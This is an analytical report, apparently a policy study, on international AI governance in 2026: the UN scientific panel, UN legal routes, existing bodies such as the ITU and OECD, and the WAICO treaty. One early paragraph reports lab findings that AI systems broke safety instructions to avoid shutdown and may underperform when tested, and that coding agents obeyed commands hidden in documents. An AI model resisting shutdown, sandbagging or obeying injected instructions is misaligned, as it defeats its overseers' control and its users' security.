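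The members first met in March. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, and published their preliminary report on 1 July. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said at the launch that they had written it in about a month and a half.

The process took 647 days from the agreement in principle to the preliminary report. Negotiating the terms took 338 days and choosing the members took another 170. The scientists did all their work in the remaining 139. A panel that already exists can therefore respond to an event within weeks, while governments that wait for an event before founding one should expect to lose well over a year. This panel's future is uncertain, because the General Assembly may decide whether to continue its mandate during the session that begins in September 2027, the year the first full report is due.

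### What the panel found, and what it could not recommend

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure them. Some models have memorised the answers to public tests during training. Others score so close to full marks that the tests can no longer show which model is more capable. Models may also detect that they are being tested, and could then perform below their ability. The panel added that companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own products, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. It compared this unfavourably with medicines and aircraft, which outsiders assess to a common standard.

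The panel also described what scientists do not know. They can't yet say whether AI's gains on individual tasks will add up to growth across an economy. Research on jobs is mixed. One American study found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15 per cent among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect. Scientists also have a poor understanding of how much AI helps people without state backing make biological weapons.

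The panel found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems and no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Attackers hid commands in documents and code, and widely used coding agents ran them in up to 84 per cent of attempts. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from codes of ethics to binding laws, but found little evidence on whether they work. Some have no means of measurement, and others measure only inputs, such as money spent.

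At the launch, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the panel's role, according to a United Nations transcript. Ressa said the restriction was deliberate and made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

The resolution also confines the panel to non-military matters, so the preliminary report leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. This is a large omission, because governments may care more about the military uses of AI than any others, and the same model can often serve both military and civilian purposes.

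In practice, the members came close to making recommendations rather than only assessments. They wrote that agentic AI "demands action" and that developers need legal incentives to build safer systems. They called a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. A reader could easily draw a policy programme from these statements, though none of them is an instruction.

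### How a panel gains or loses trust

A panel's expert authority rests on its knowledge and its independence, and outsiders can check its independence more easily. Members of the UN panel have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The UN University employs the staff who help with drafting, but they answer to the panel on substance. Members must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their term. The resolution does not require these disclosures to be public, although it does require this of donors' gifts. The preliminary report names four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

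Ukraine abstained in February because of a possible conflict of this kind. Its delegate said that the expert Russia had nominated had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. Britain supported the panel but urged its members to agree on procedures for handling evidence and disagreement, and to publish them. That request is sensible, because readers who don't know how the panel settles disputes have to take its consensus on trust.

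McNeil (2026) makes a different criticism in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*. He argues that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is a political choice, even under a scientific mandate. The panel warns that a few companies hold too much power, but it also favours spreading AI quickly through poorer countries, which would depend on investment from those same companies. McNeil adds that the panel has not yet backed up its claim to be independent.

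Some passages in the report support him. The report is favourable to both the UN platform and a Global Fund on AI that Guterres had proposed. Guterres also drew up the list of panel members and runs the organisation that houses the panel's secretariat. The wording is cautious, saying only that the fund "may help", and there is no sign that anyone dictated it. Even so, a panel that wants sceptical governments to trust it would do well to avoid its host's own proposals.

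The two AI panels are also not fully independent of each other, so when they agree, it is partly because the same people have read the same studies. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN panel cites that report for several findings, including its account of the evidence dilemma.

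Government sign-off is harder to judge. Bengio said that people with experience of the IPCC had advised the UN panel to keep science and policy apart, and he mentioned the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. Without sign-off, no government can water down a finding, and the text is ready much sooner. The argument for sign-off is that a government that has approved every line can't easily claim later that the science is wrong. Governments haven't approved any of the text in either AI report, so they remain free to dismiss both.

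Consensus among scientists can also soften a report's conclusions. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. A minister who reads it as a central estimate may underestimate how concerned many members are. The full text includes a disclaimer that no member is expected to endorse every point.

Regional balance brings in governments that other AI bodies leave out. The UN panel's members come from 37 countries, and its report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for a large group of developing countries, recalled the group's call for fair inclusion in AI governance, and Mexico's delegate welcomed the geographic balance of the appointments. Balancing the membership probably reduces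 scientific quality very little, since there were 2,600 candidates to choose from. But it can't correct the imbalance in existing research, and the panel notes that most studies of AI's effects come from rich, English-speaking settings.

The United States matters more than any other country here, because it has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. Two Americans sit on the UN panel, but their government opposed its creation. The countries named as nominating advisers to the 2026 Safety Report include China and India but not the United States. Neither panel can expect much help from the US government in getting information from American companies.

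Much of the best evidence about AI, such as how a model behaves with millions of users or in internal tests, belongs to its developer. The UN panel's mandate is to analyse "existing research", and it has no right to demand records or test a model. It could write about the Hugging Face attack within weeks partly because OpenAI and METR had already published their investigations. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed drafts of the 2026 Safety Report, which gives its writers access to some of what the companies know, but only what the companies choose to share.

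### Does shared evidence lead to rules?

When Guterres presented the UN report, he said, "We can no longer say we did not know." The hope is that governments will find it easier to agree on rules if they agree on the facts. The IPCC is the longest test of that hope, and its early record looks impressive. The General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate convention four months after the IPCC's first report. Governments adopted the text in 1992, and it entered into force in March 1994.

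But governments had wanted, or at least considered, a climate convention before they saw the evidence. When the General Assembly endorsed the IPCC in December 1988, it also asked for ideas on what a convention might contain. The convention they agreed in 1992 set no binding limit on any country's emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits for richer countries, but the United States never ratified it. After six rounds of assessment, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 50 per cent higher than in 1990. At the launch of the UN report, an AFP journalist told Bengio that three decades of explaining climate science had not worked.

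The IPCC's October 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming shows what a panel can achieve and where its influence stops. Governments had requested the report and approved its summary by consensus, but this did not commit them to much. Two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" it. In Britain, however, the government asked its climate advisers within days of the report's publication whether the findings called for a stricter national target. The advisers recommended cutting net emissions to zero by 2050, and this target became law in June 2019.

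The British case comes close to authority in Hurd's scheme, because Britain accepted a burden without facing a penalty for refusing. It already had a climate law, an expert committee to interpret the science and broad support in Parliament. The four objecting governments all had large oil or gas industries. They had read the same summary as Britain, so a difference in information can't explain why they responded differently. Shared evidence seems to speed up governments that already lean towards acting and to have little effect on those with a strong interest in not acting.

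Neither AI report has had nearly as long to influence governments, and any influence so far is hard to separate from that of everything else governments were hearing. In their forewords to the 2026 Safety Report, ministers from Britain and India both describe it as useful to policymakers, but neither names a decision that followed from the first edition. One modest effect is easier to trace. In 2025, researchers at a conference in Singapore, supported by the country's government, built on the first edition to draw up a list of priorities for safety research. This was coordination among scientists and placed no duty on any developer.

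Bengio replied to the AFP journalist that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. Scientists can argue for particular policies elsewhere, as he does. This is a reasonable defence of the panel's restraint, but it doesn't answer the journalist's point, since the IPCC also keeps to assessment and emissions rose anyway. Giving the UN panel the right to recommend policies would probably not help much, because the governments that refused to welcome the 2018 report objected to what it implied and would have objected more strongly to an explicit recommendation.

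A panel can do more for rules that governments already want. In its September brief, the UN panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer dependably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. It also reviewed incident reporting in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. Germany and Singapore proposed mandatory incident reporting that month, which would need an agreed definition of what to report. Rival governments would more easily accept a definition from 40 scientists in 37 countries than one drafted in Washington or Beijing.

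## Can existing international bodies take on the job?

The UN panel can define a serious AI incident, but it can't make anyone report one. A duty to report would need a body with a different mandate. Many international organisations already have mandates that touch on AI, and some lawyers conclude that governments don't need to create a new one.

LawAI describes a stronger and a weaker version of this argument. In the stronger version, international law already regulates AI, because most of its principles don't depend on any particular technology. A government that attacks civilians with an autonomous drone breaks the laws of war just as it would with artillery. In 1949, the International Court of Justice also set out a general duty on states not to knowingly allow activities on their territory that violate other states' rights. That duty might cover a government that knows a company's AI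 agents are breaking into foreign computers and does nothing. States also relied on existing law to deal with submarine warfare and cyberwar, with mixed success. In the weaker version, the law has gaps, but governments will fill them by adapting existing institutions and treaties. For example, the G20 could add a coordinating committee on AI, or the members of a treaty could adopt a resolution on how it applies to AI systems.

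UN bodies have already done a good deal of this work, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes much of it. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021 and later published tools that governments can use to assess their own readiness. Also in 2021, the UN human rights office called for a ban on AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. General Assembly resolutions stress that international law applies to military AI.

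Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, replied to this line of thinking in July 2026. He argues that the UN treats AI as something countries receive and must learn to use well. The UN has no meaningful presence where companies build, evaluate and release the models, and no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work.

Both claims can be true, since rules may exist without anyone being able to check whether developers follow them. Suppose a company's agents break into a hospital network abroad and the victim's government invokes the 1949 duty. The victim's government would have to show that the other government knew, and much of the evidence would be in the developer's internal records, which no UN agency has a right to demand. Existing law therefore helps most after a harm that everyone can see, and much less with a dangerous model that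 nobody outside the company has tested. To close that gap, an existing body would need a mandate, qualified staff and access to the models. The UN has two legal routes to a mandate.

### What the General Assembly can create

Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. Article 22 of the UN Charter lets the Assembly create subsidiary organs by resolution, without a treaty or ratification. The Assembly founded the children's fund UNICEF this way in 1946 and the UN Environment Programme in 1972. But its resolutions are only recommendations, except on internal matters such as the UN budget, so it can't oblige any state to admit inspectors from an AI office it creates.

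The UN can legally establish a new body very quickly. In September 2014, as Ebola spread in West Africa, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon proposed a UN emergency mission. The General Assembly backed the proposal unanimously on 19 September, and the mission had a headquarters in Accra, Ghana, before the end of the month. The UN's AI panel took much longer because governments bargained over its terms, not because any legal rule required the delay.

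The countries affected by Ebola wanted help, but the Syrian government did not want an investigation of war crimes, and Russia had vetoed several Security Council resolutions on the war. In December 2016, the General Assembly bypassed the Council and voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to create a body to collect evidence for future trials. Its first head took office the following summer. The Syrian government didn't admit the investigators, so they worked from abroad with documents, videos and witnesses. They still built an archive that prosecutors in other countries could use.

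An AI evaluation unit could end up in either position. Accascina proposes that the UN start with a small standing unit, using existing assets such as the UN International Computing Centre. Developers would extend their voluntary testing agreements with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to the UN unit. He thinks they have a reason to accept, because a UN evaluation would reassure customers and governments in the 191 member states that those two agencies don't serve. It might also spare companies a separate deal with each country.

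A developer may not be free to let the UN test its model. Accascina reports that US export controls took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone in 2026, and that two weeks later the Commerce Department allowed its release to about a hundred American institutions. The White House made both decisions. A government that decides which domestic institutions may use a model would surely want a say before the company showed it to a UN unit with an international staff. The UN would also have to pay the unit's evaluators, who could earn far more at the companies they were testing. Accascina's proposal relies on UN80, a reform programme that the UN launched in 2025 while it was short of cash and looking for savings.

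So the Assembly could probably set up such a unit within months, but the unit would depend on invitations. Without them, it could still study models that anyone can download, as the Syria investigators studied what they could obtain from outside. That would leave out the unreleased systems that caused the incidents of summer 2026.

### What the Security Council can order

Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can bind all UN members, who agree under Article 25 of the Charter to carry out its decisions whether or not they voted for them. If the Council finds a threat to international peace, it can impose sanctions, authorise force or create a body with inspection rights. The Council decides what counts as a threat. In 2014 it included the Ebola epidemic, and it could include a dangerous AI system too.

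Iraq provides the strongest precedent. On 3 April 1991, weeks after a US-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, the Council adopted resolution 687. It required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. It also created a special commission to inspect sites and gave the nuclear work to the IAEA. The first inspectors, from the IAEA, arrived six weeks after the vote. Within months, they uncovered a secret uranium enrichment programme that the agency's routine inspections had missed.

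The inspectors' access depended on much more than a legal text. Iraq had just lost a war, and sanctions on its oil exports would stay until the inspectors were satisfied. Iraqi officials still hid documents and once held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days. In Hurd's terms, Iraq obeyed out of fear and self-interest, and it cheated when it thought it could. No one has comparable leverage over the United States or China.

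Two later resolutions placed duties on every state. The Council adopted resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. It required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism and asked them to report on progress within 90 days. In April 2004, seven months after President George W. Bush called for it, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which requires states to pass and enforce laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state actors. A committee reviews states' reports but has no inspectors, and two years after the resolution was adopted, about sixty states had not sent a first report.

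Resolution 1540 looks like the better model for AI, because frontier developers are also private parties that international law regulates mainly through governments. A similar resolution could require every state to license the frontier developers on its territory and to report serious incidents to a committee. It would need no treaty and could bind states from the day of the vote.

The obstacle is the veto, since a resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it. The permanent members gave up very little when they passed resolution 1540 in 2004, because it left their own nuclear arsenals alone. The burden of a resolution on AI would fall mainly on the United States and China, where the leading developers are, and either could veto it. The Council might well agree quickly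 on keeping AI weapons from terrorists, but it is much less likely to agree on rules for developers such as OpenAI or DeepSeek.

The veto doesn't prevent discussion, because it doesn't apply to procedural votes. On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

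The Security Council can't replace an agreement between the United States and China, but if they reached one, the Council could give it legal force and extend it to all countries within days. The Council endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran on 20 July 2015, six days after Iran and six other governments concluded it.

### Four organisations already working on AI

Several organisations outside the Assembly and the Council already work on AI. Each would need something different before it could examine frontier models or have others examine them.

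| Organisation | Mandate | What would have to change | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Radio frequencies, satellite orbits, telecommunications standards and digital development | A new task from its 194 members, AI testers and agreements with developers | In practice, any large group of members, or the developers' home governments |
| ISO and IEC | Voluntary technical standards | A standard for testing dangerous capabilities, which others would apply | More than a quarter of the votes on a draft |
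| OECD | Economic policy and data for 38 mostly rich members | A move from companies' own reports to independent checks | Any member, because decisions need consensus |
| Council of Europe | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | An additional treaty that gives inspectors access | No single state, but each can refuse to join |

The ITU has the widest membership of the four, and it had a rare opportunity to change direction in November 2026, when its highest body, the Plenipotentiary Conference, met in Doha. The conference meets only once every four years, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference opens in Doha to tackle key global technology challenges* (2026). It opened less than four months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. By the end, 179 member states had agreed to promote secure and interoperable uses of AI, support international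 AI standards and help developing countries build skills, but none of these priorities involves examining a developer's models. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) lists them beside submarine cables, emergency communications and radio spectrum for exploring the Moon.

The conference also approved the ITU's strategic and financial plans for 2028 to 2031, according to InfoCom's *Η ITU θέτει προτεραιότητες για AI και ανθεκτικά δίκτυα* (2026). A 48-member council runs the ITU between conferences and could adjust its work, but a major new task would probably have to wait for the next conference, in 2030.

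The ITU's members accept binding rules on radio because every country suffers if transmitters interfere with each other. They have been far less willing to extend the ITU's authority to the internet. At a 2012 conference in Dubai, 89 states signed a revised telecommunications treaty, but the United States, the United Kingdom and many others refused, partly because they feared government control of the internet. A proposal to inspect AI companies through the ITU would very likely reopen that dispute. The ITU's work on AI has mostly been to bring people together. It runs the annual AI for Good summit with more than 50 UN partners, and a new AI for Good Global Commission held its first meeting at the summit in July 2026 (IISD, 2026).

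ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations outside telecommunications, are in some ways better placed. Their members are national standards institutes and committees, so a government can't veto a draft on its own. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Their joint committee on AI, set up in 2017, has an American secretariat and held its first meeting in Beijing, which suggests that rivals can continue technical work when political talks stall.

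Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023 and describes how an organisation should manage its AI work. Companies can hire an independent auditor to certify that they meet it, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The auditor checks whether the company has procedures for assessing risk, assigning responsibility and correcting errors. Outsiders can learn something from the certificate about how a developer is run, but almost nothing about whether its newest model can hack into a bank's computer systems.

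A standard for testing such capabilities would be more useful, but ISO standards typically take about three years to write. At the growth rates used earlier, AI systems would by then be completing tasks at least 27 times as long as when drafting began. The committee could shorten the process by standardising how testers work (their independence, record-keeping and access) and leaving the tests to be updated elsewhere. Compliance would remain voluntary until a government or a large customer required it.

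The OECD has done more than any other international body to collect information from developers. It has also acted quickly. An expert group began drafting its AI principles in September 2018, and governments adopted them in May 2019 with the support of the first Trump administration. The principles aren't legally binding, but the G20 drew on them a month later, and the European Union's AI Act uses a definition of an AI system close to the OECD's.

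The Global Partnership on AI, a separate body, turned out less ambitious than the idea it grew from. According to LawAI, France and Canada imagined an intergovernmental panel on AI in 2018, modelled on the IPCC. The partnership that fifteen founding members launched in June 2020 was instead a forum for experts and governments. It produced research and pilot projects, but governments later commissioned two other scientific panels, so they evidently didn't think the partnership was filling that role. In July 2024, its members merged it into the OECD's work on AI. Governments no longer had to run two overlapping programmes, and the OECD gained partners outside its membership, including India.

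The OECD also runs the reporting framework for the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. G7 leaders began work on the code at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023 and published it that October. The framework opened in February 2025, and in April, 23 months after the summit, the OECD published the first reports, from 20 organisations. Companies describe how they identify risks, test their systems and protect them from theft. They all answer the same questions, which makes it easier to spot a developer that says little about a subject its competitors discuss in detail. But taking part is voluntary, and the OECD doesn't audit the answers.

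The OECD could go further by adapting one of its older programmes. Since 1981, a binding OECD decision has required members to accept chemical safety data from each other's laboratories, as long as the tests follow common methods. National inspectors check the laboratories, so the OECD needs no inspectorate of its own. India, Brazil and South Africa have joined the programme without becoming OECD members. An equivalent for AI would let a country without its own testers rely on a British or Japanese evaluation, which is close to what Accascina wants from the UN. It would be harder to set up, because a standard test for skin irritation stays useful for decades, while new models can make an AI test obsolete within months. China is also outside the OECD, and a single member can block a binding decision.

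The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, is separate from the European Union. In May 2024 it adopted a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Negotiators from Europe, the United States, Canada, Japan and elsewhere had worked on it for about two years. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on 5 September, the first day they could. The convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members, but a year later it still did not have them.

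The convention requires its parties to assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights and to give people a way to complain. It applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's duties directly or take other measures to address the risks. The convention exempts national security, and it exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most of what a frontier developer does before releasing a model would not meet that condition, though breaking into an outside organisation's computers during a test might.

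The Council of Europe could run inspections. Its anti-torture committee has visited prisons and police stations since 1990, and member states must let it in. But that committee has its own treaty, which every member has ratified, and the buildings it visits belong to governments that agreed to the visits. An AI protocol would have to reach companies that are mostly based in two countries outside the organisation. The United States signed the convention under President Biden, but Trump's speech in September 2026 makes ratification during his term very unlikely.

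### The first Global Dialogue

In July 2026, governments also gained a regular UN meeting on AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly had established together with the scientific panel. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia led the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to the United Nations (2026), governments, companies, civil society and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations beforehand. The session's themes were opportunities, the divide between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights.

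Some outsiders had hoped that the Dialogue would produce texts for governments to adopt. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a roadmap with several annexes. The first, which the UN panel would develop with regulators, was a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It would define shared risk categories, specify when developers must disclose information, and set minimum transparency requirements. Another annex was a negotiated declaration on AI and the integrity of information, including safeguards for elections.

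The session's results were more modest. The panel presented its preliminary report, and Guterres named four priorities, which IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Hickok and colleagues report that he also announced a pledge on child safety, a network for building AI skills, a Global Fund for AI and an initiative on environmental transparency. These may be valuable, especially for countries with little AI expertise. But they came from the Secretary-General and do not bind governments, and none gives anyone access to a frontier model.

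No one could reasonably expect much more from two days of talks among 193 governments with no mandate to adopt rules. The Dialogue's advantage over smaller groups is that it includes every UN member state. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) stresses that all of them can speak there on an equal footing, along with companies, researchers and civil society. A minister from a country with no AI laboratories can question the governments of countries that have them. Those governments don't have to answer, though, and they can hold their real negotiations elsewhere.

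The next session is in New York in May 2027, when the chairs are supposed to look for common understandings on priorities. Guterres will have left office by then. His successor will have to decide how much effort to put into initiatives associated with Guterres, one of which, the fund, still needs money.

### The September proposals and their follow-up

The agent attack on Hugging Face began four days after the Dialogue ended, and by September governments were asking for much more. The proposals at the General Assembly differed mainly in legal weight. According to Regroup Playbook, Britain wanted global principles and Guterres wanted a framework for assessing risk. Governments could adopt either by declaration. Austria wanted an instrument on autonomous weapons. Türkiye proposed a convention and Singapore a framework convention, both of which would need negotiation and ratification. A framework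 convention usually sets general aims and leaves detailed duties to later protocols, so it tends to be easier to sign but slower to have any effect.

The proposal with the most support came from Finland and Norway on 21 September. At its launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries backed it, by the Finnish count in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included Finland's president and prime minister and the president of the European Commission. Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates were represented, but the United States, China, Britain and France were not, as Hindustan Times reported in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

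The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation.
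- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The third demand suggests that current mechanisms won't be enough, but the commitment is only to explore a new one. The declaration creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined. It also doesn't ask anyone to slow down or pause AI development, according to Enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek account of an interview that the two leaders gave to Politico. In the interview, Finland's President Alexander Stubb said he would personally prefer something like the IAEA within the UN. He wanted to leave the form open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of its connection with the UN, apparently a reference to Trump.

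Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was already looking beyond the UN. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports from the same interview that he hoped the G7 and the British presidency of the G20 in 2027 would take up the subject, because he considered both groups more focused. China and the United States both belong to the G20, so a smaller forum can include the countries that matter most, but it would leave out most of the countries that already have no part in the main AI discussions.

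Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls made that week but thought they lacked practical measures. He wanted every country to license AI companies, make them liable for serious harm and keep any that failed basic safety requirements out of its market. National governments could start on this without an international body, but the approach would work best for large markets, since a developer threatened with exclusion from a small country might leave.

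President Emmanuel Macron of France organised the most visible follow-up, a meeting on 9 November of about fifty leaders, company heads, researchers and experts, held in Paris and online. He said that all of them had made commitments on three priorities: independent public assessment of models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers (NDTV, *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*, 2026). Seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed the resulting Paris Call. They promised to disclose known risks and to plan ways of shutting a model down. Evaluations are to cover malicious use and loss of control, and the non-sensitive results are to go into a public directory.

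The Paris Call is more specific than the September declaration, and companies that could carry it out have signed it. But the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The public directory can help outsiders judge whether the companies meant it, by showing which results appear and which are missing. At the same meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical exchanges but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.

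On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore closer work between AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, on testing and security. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* also mentions cooperation on international standards and in multilateral forums, but not the institution that Støre had asked UN members to explore seven weeks earlier. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, did say he would put AI at the forefront of the G20's discussions in 2027.

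These steps addressed the declaration's requests on testing and incident reports, largely through voluntary promises and cooperation between national agencies. There was much less progress on a new institution. The Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign had set a harder deadline in September 2025. In *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), it urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI system may cross. With three months left, the governments at the General Assembly were still proposing what kind of text to negotiate.

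## Can a new treaty organisation be founded in time?

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Treaty organisations are usually the slowest institutions to build, so WAICO is a useful test of how quickly one can be founded.

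### From proposal to ratification

The Chinese government proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), and the signing came 355 days later. The IAEA took almost three years to go from proposal to signing. WAICO moved faster in large part because it had a single sponsor. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, calls it a project "devised and so far executed by one state".

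Little of the preparation was public. No country formally announced that it would join until the signing ceremony, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. But President Putin had backed the idea in February 2026 during talks with President Xi, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*. Kazakhstan had also posted the agreement online for public comment until 15 July, the day before the signing, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*.

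Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, including Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, Serbia and South Africa. It does not list the United States, India, Japan, the United Kingdom or any member of the European Union.

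The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force, as did the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents. China's legislature ratified it 113 days after the signing, on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Russia's government accepted it less than two weeks later and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*.

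It is unclear whether a third state had ratified by December. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date the agreement enters into force. But it gives the same date for the Russian decree and names no third state, so the date may apply only to the decree.

WAICO was not yet operating in November. On 9 November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that 38 countries were now founding members and that China would keep working to get the organisation running, according to 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). China itself had ratified the agreement 468 days after the organisation was proposed. At the growth rates used earlier, the tasks that AI systems can complete would have become four to fourteen times longer in that time.

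### What the members agreed to

The agreement creates a Council, which includes all members and makes the decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. Magliveras explains that the Council can meet only if at least two-thirds of the members attend. It must try to decide by consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough.

These rules allow a minority of the membership to decide. With 38 members, the Council needs 26 for a quorum. If only those 26 attend and all vote, 18 can carry a decision. Magliveras does the same calculation for the original 29 signatories and gets 13, but two-thirds of the 20-member quorum rounds up to 14. He also worries about what would happen if WAICO started with only three members. Two would then make a quorum, and a single vote could carry a decision, but only if the other member present abstained.

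According to Magliveras, no member has a veto, so other countries could outvote China. They may hesitate to, because China hosts the organisation and has the most AI technology to share with them.

Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. The Council has to settle the details and may take account of how rich each country is. WAICO can also earn money from its projects and accept gifts from governments, companies and individuals, as long as the Council approves and the gifts don't distort its work. AI companies could therefore help fund the organisation. A member can leave after giving at least a year's notice, but it must pay what it owes.

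WAICO's functions are mostly about development. It is meant to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, train people, encourage open-source software, and help members align their strategies, rules and technical standards. It deals only with civilian AI. None of the functions Magliveras describes involves inspecting a company or testing a model before release.

Magliveras thinks WAICO might still produce binding rules, as principles and guidelines that would need no further treaty. That seems optimistic. The agreement refers to coordinating rules and building consensus, and members may be unwilling to accept duties that the Council tries to impose.

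### One point out of five

A month before the signing, WAICO existed mainly as a proposal. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared it with fourteen other AI governance instruments and institutions, including the EU's AI Act, the OECD principles and the UN panel and Dialogue. To score formal machinery, they checked whether each one had published its charter, had its own secretariat and budget, set out how members vote and made clear who belongs, with a point for every yes. The AI Act got all five points. WAICO got one, the same as China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and a statement by the BRICS countries, which are both only declarations.

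They also scored what each text emphasises, using the formula

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety),

where each term is 0, 0.5 or 1. WAICO scored +2 and the AI Act −2, while the UN panel and Dialogue together scored 0. WAICO and the 2023 initiative were the only cases that combined membership open to every state with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. This was the study's main finding, and it helps explain why so many developing countries signed.

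But the formula has three positive terms and two negative ones, so a text that gave full weight to all five values would score +1 and look tilted towards sovereignty and development. The comparison is also uneven, as Guey and colleagues acknowledge, because they took WAICO's aims from a founding statement and several of its rivals' aims from negotiated legal texts. Early declarations tend to be broad because nobody has yet bargained over the details.

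The signed agreement makes it possible to redo the score for formal machinery:

| Component | In the agreement | In practice by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Yes | Signed; entry into force unconfirmed |
| Secretariat | Yes, in Shanghai | Still being set up |
| Budget | Sources of money, but no amounts | Scale of contributions still to be settled |
| Voting rules | Yes | No known Council vote |
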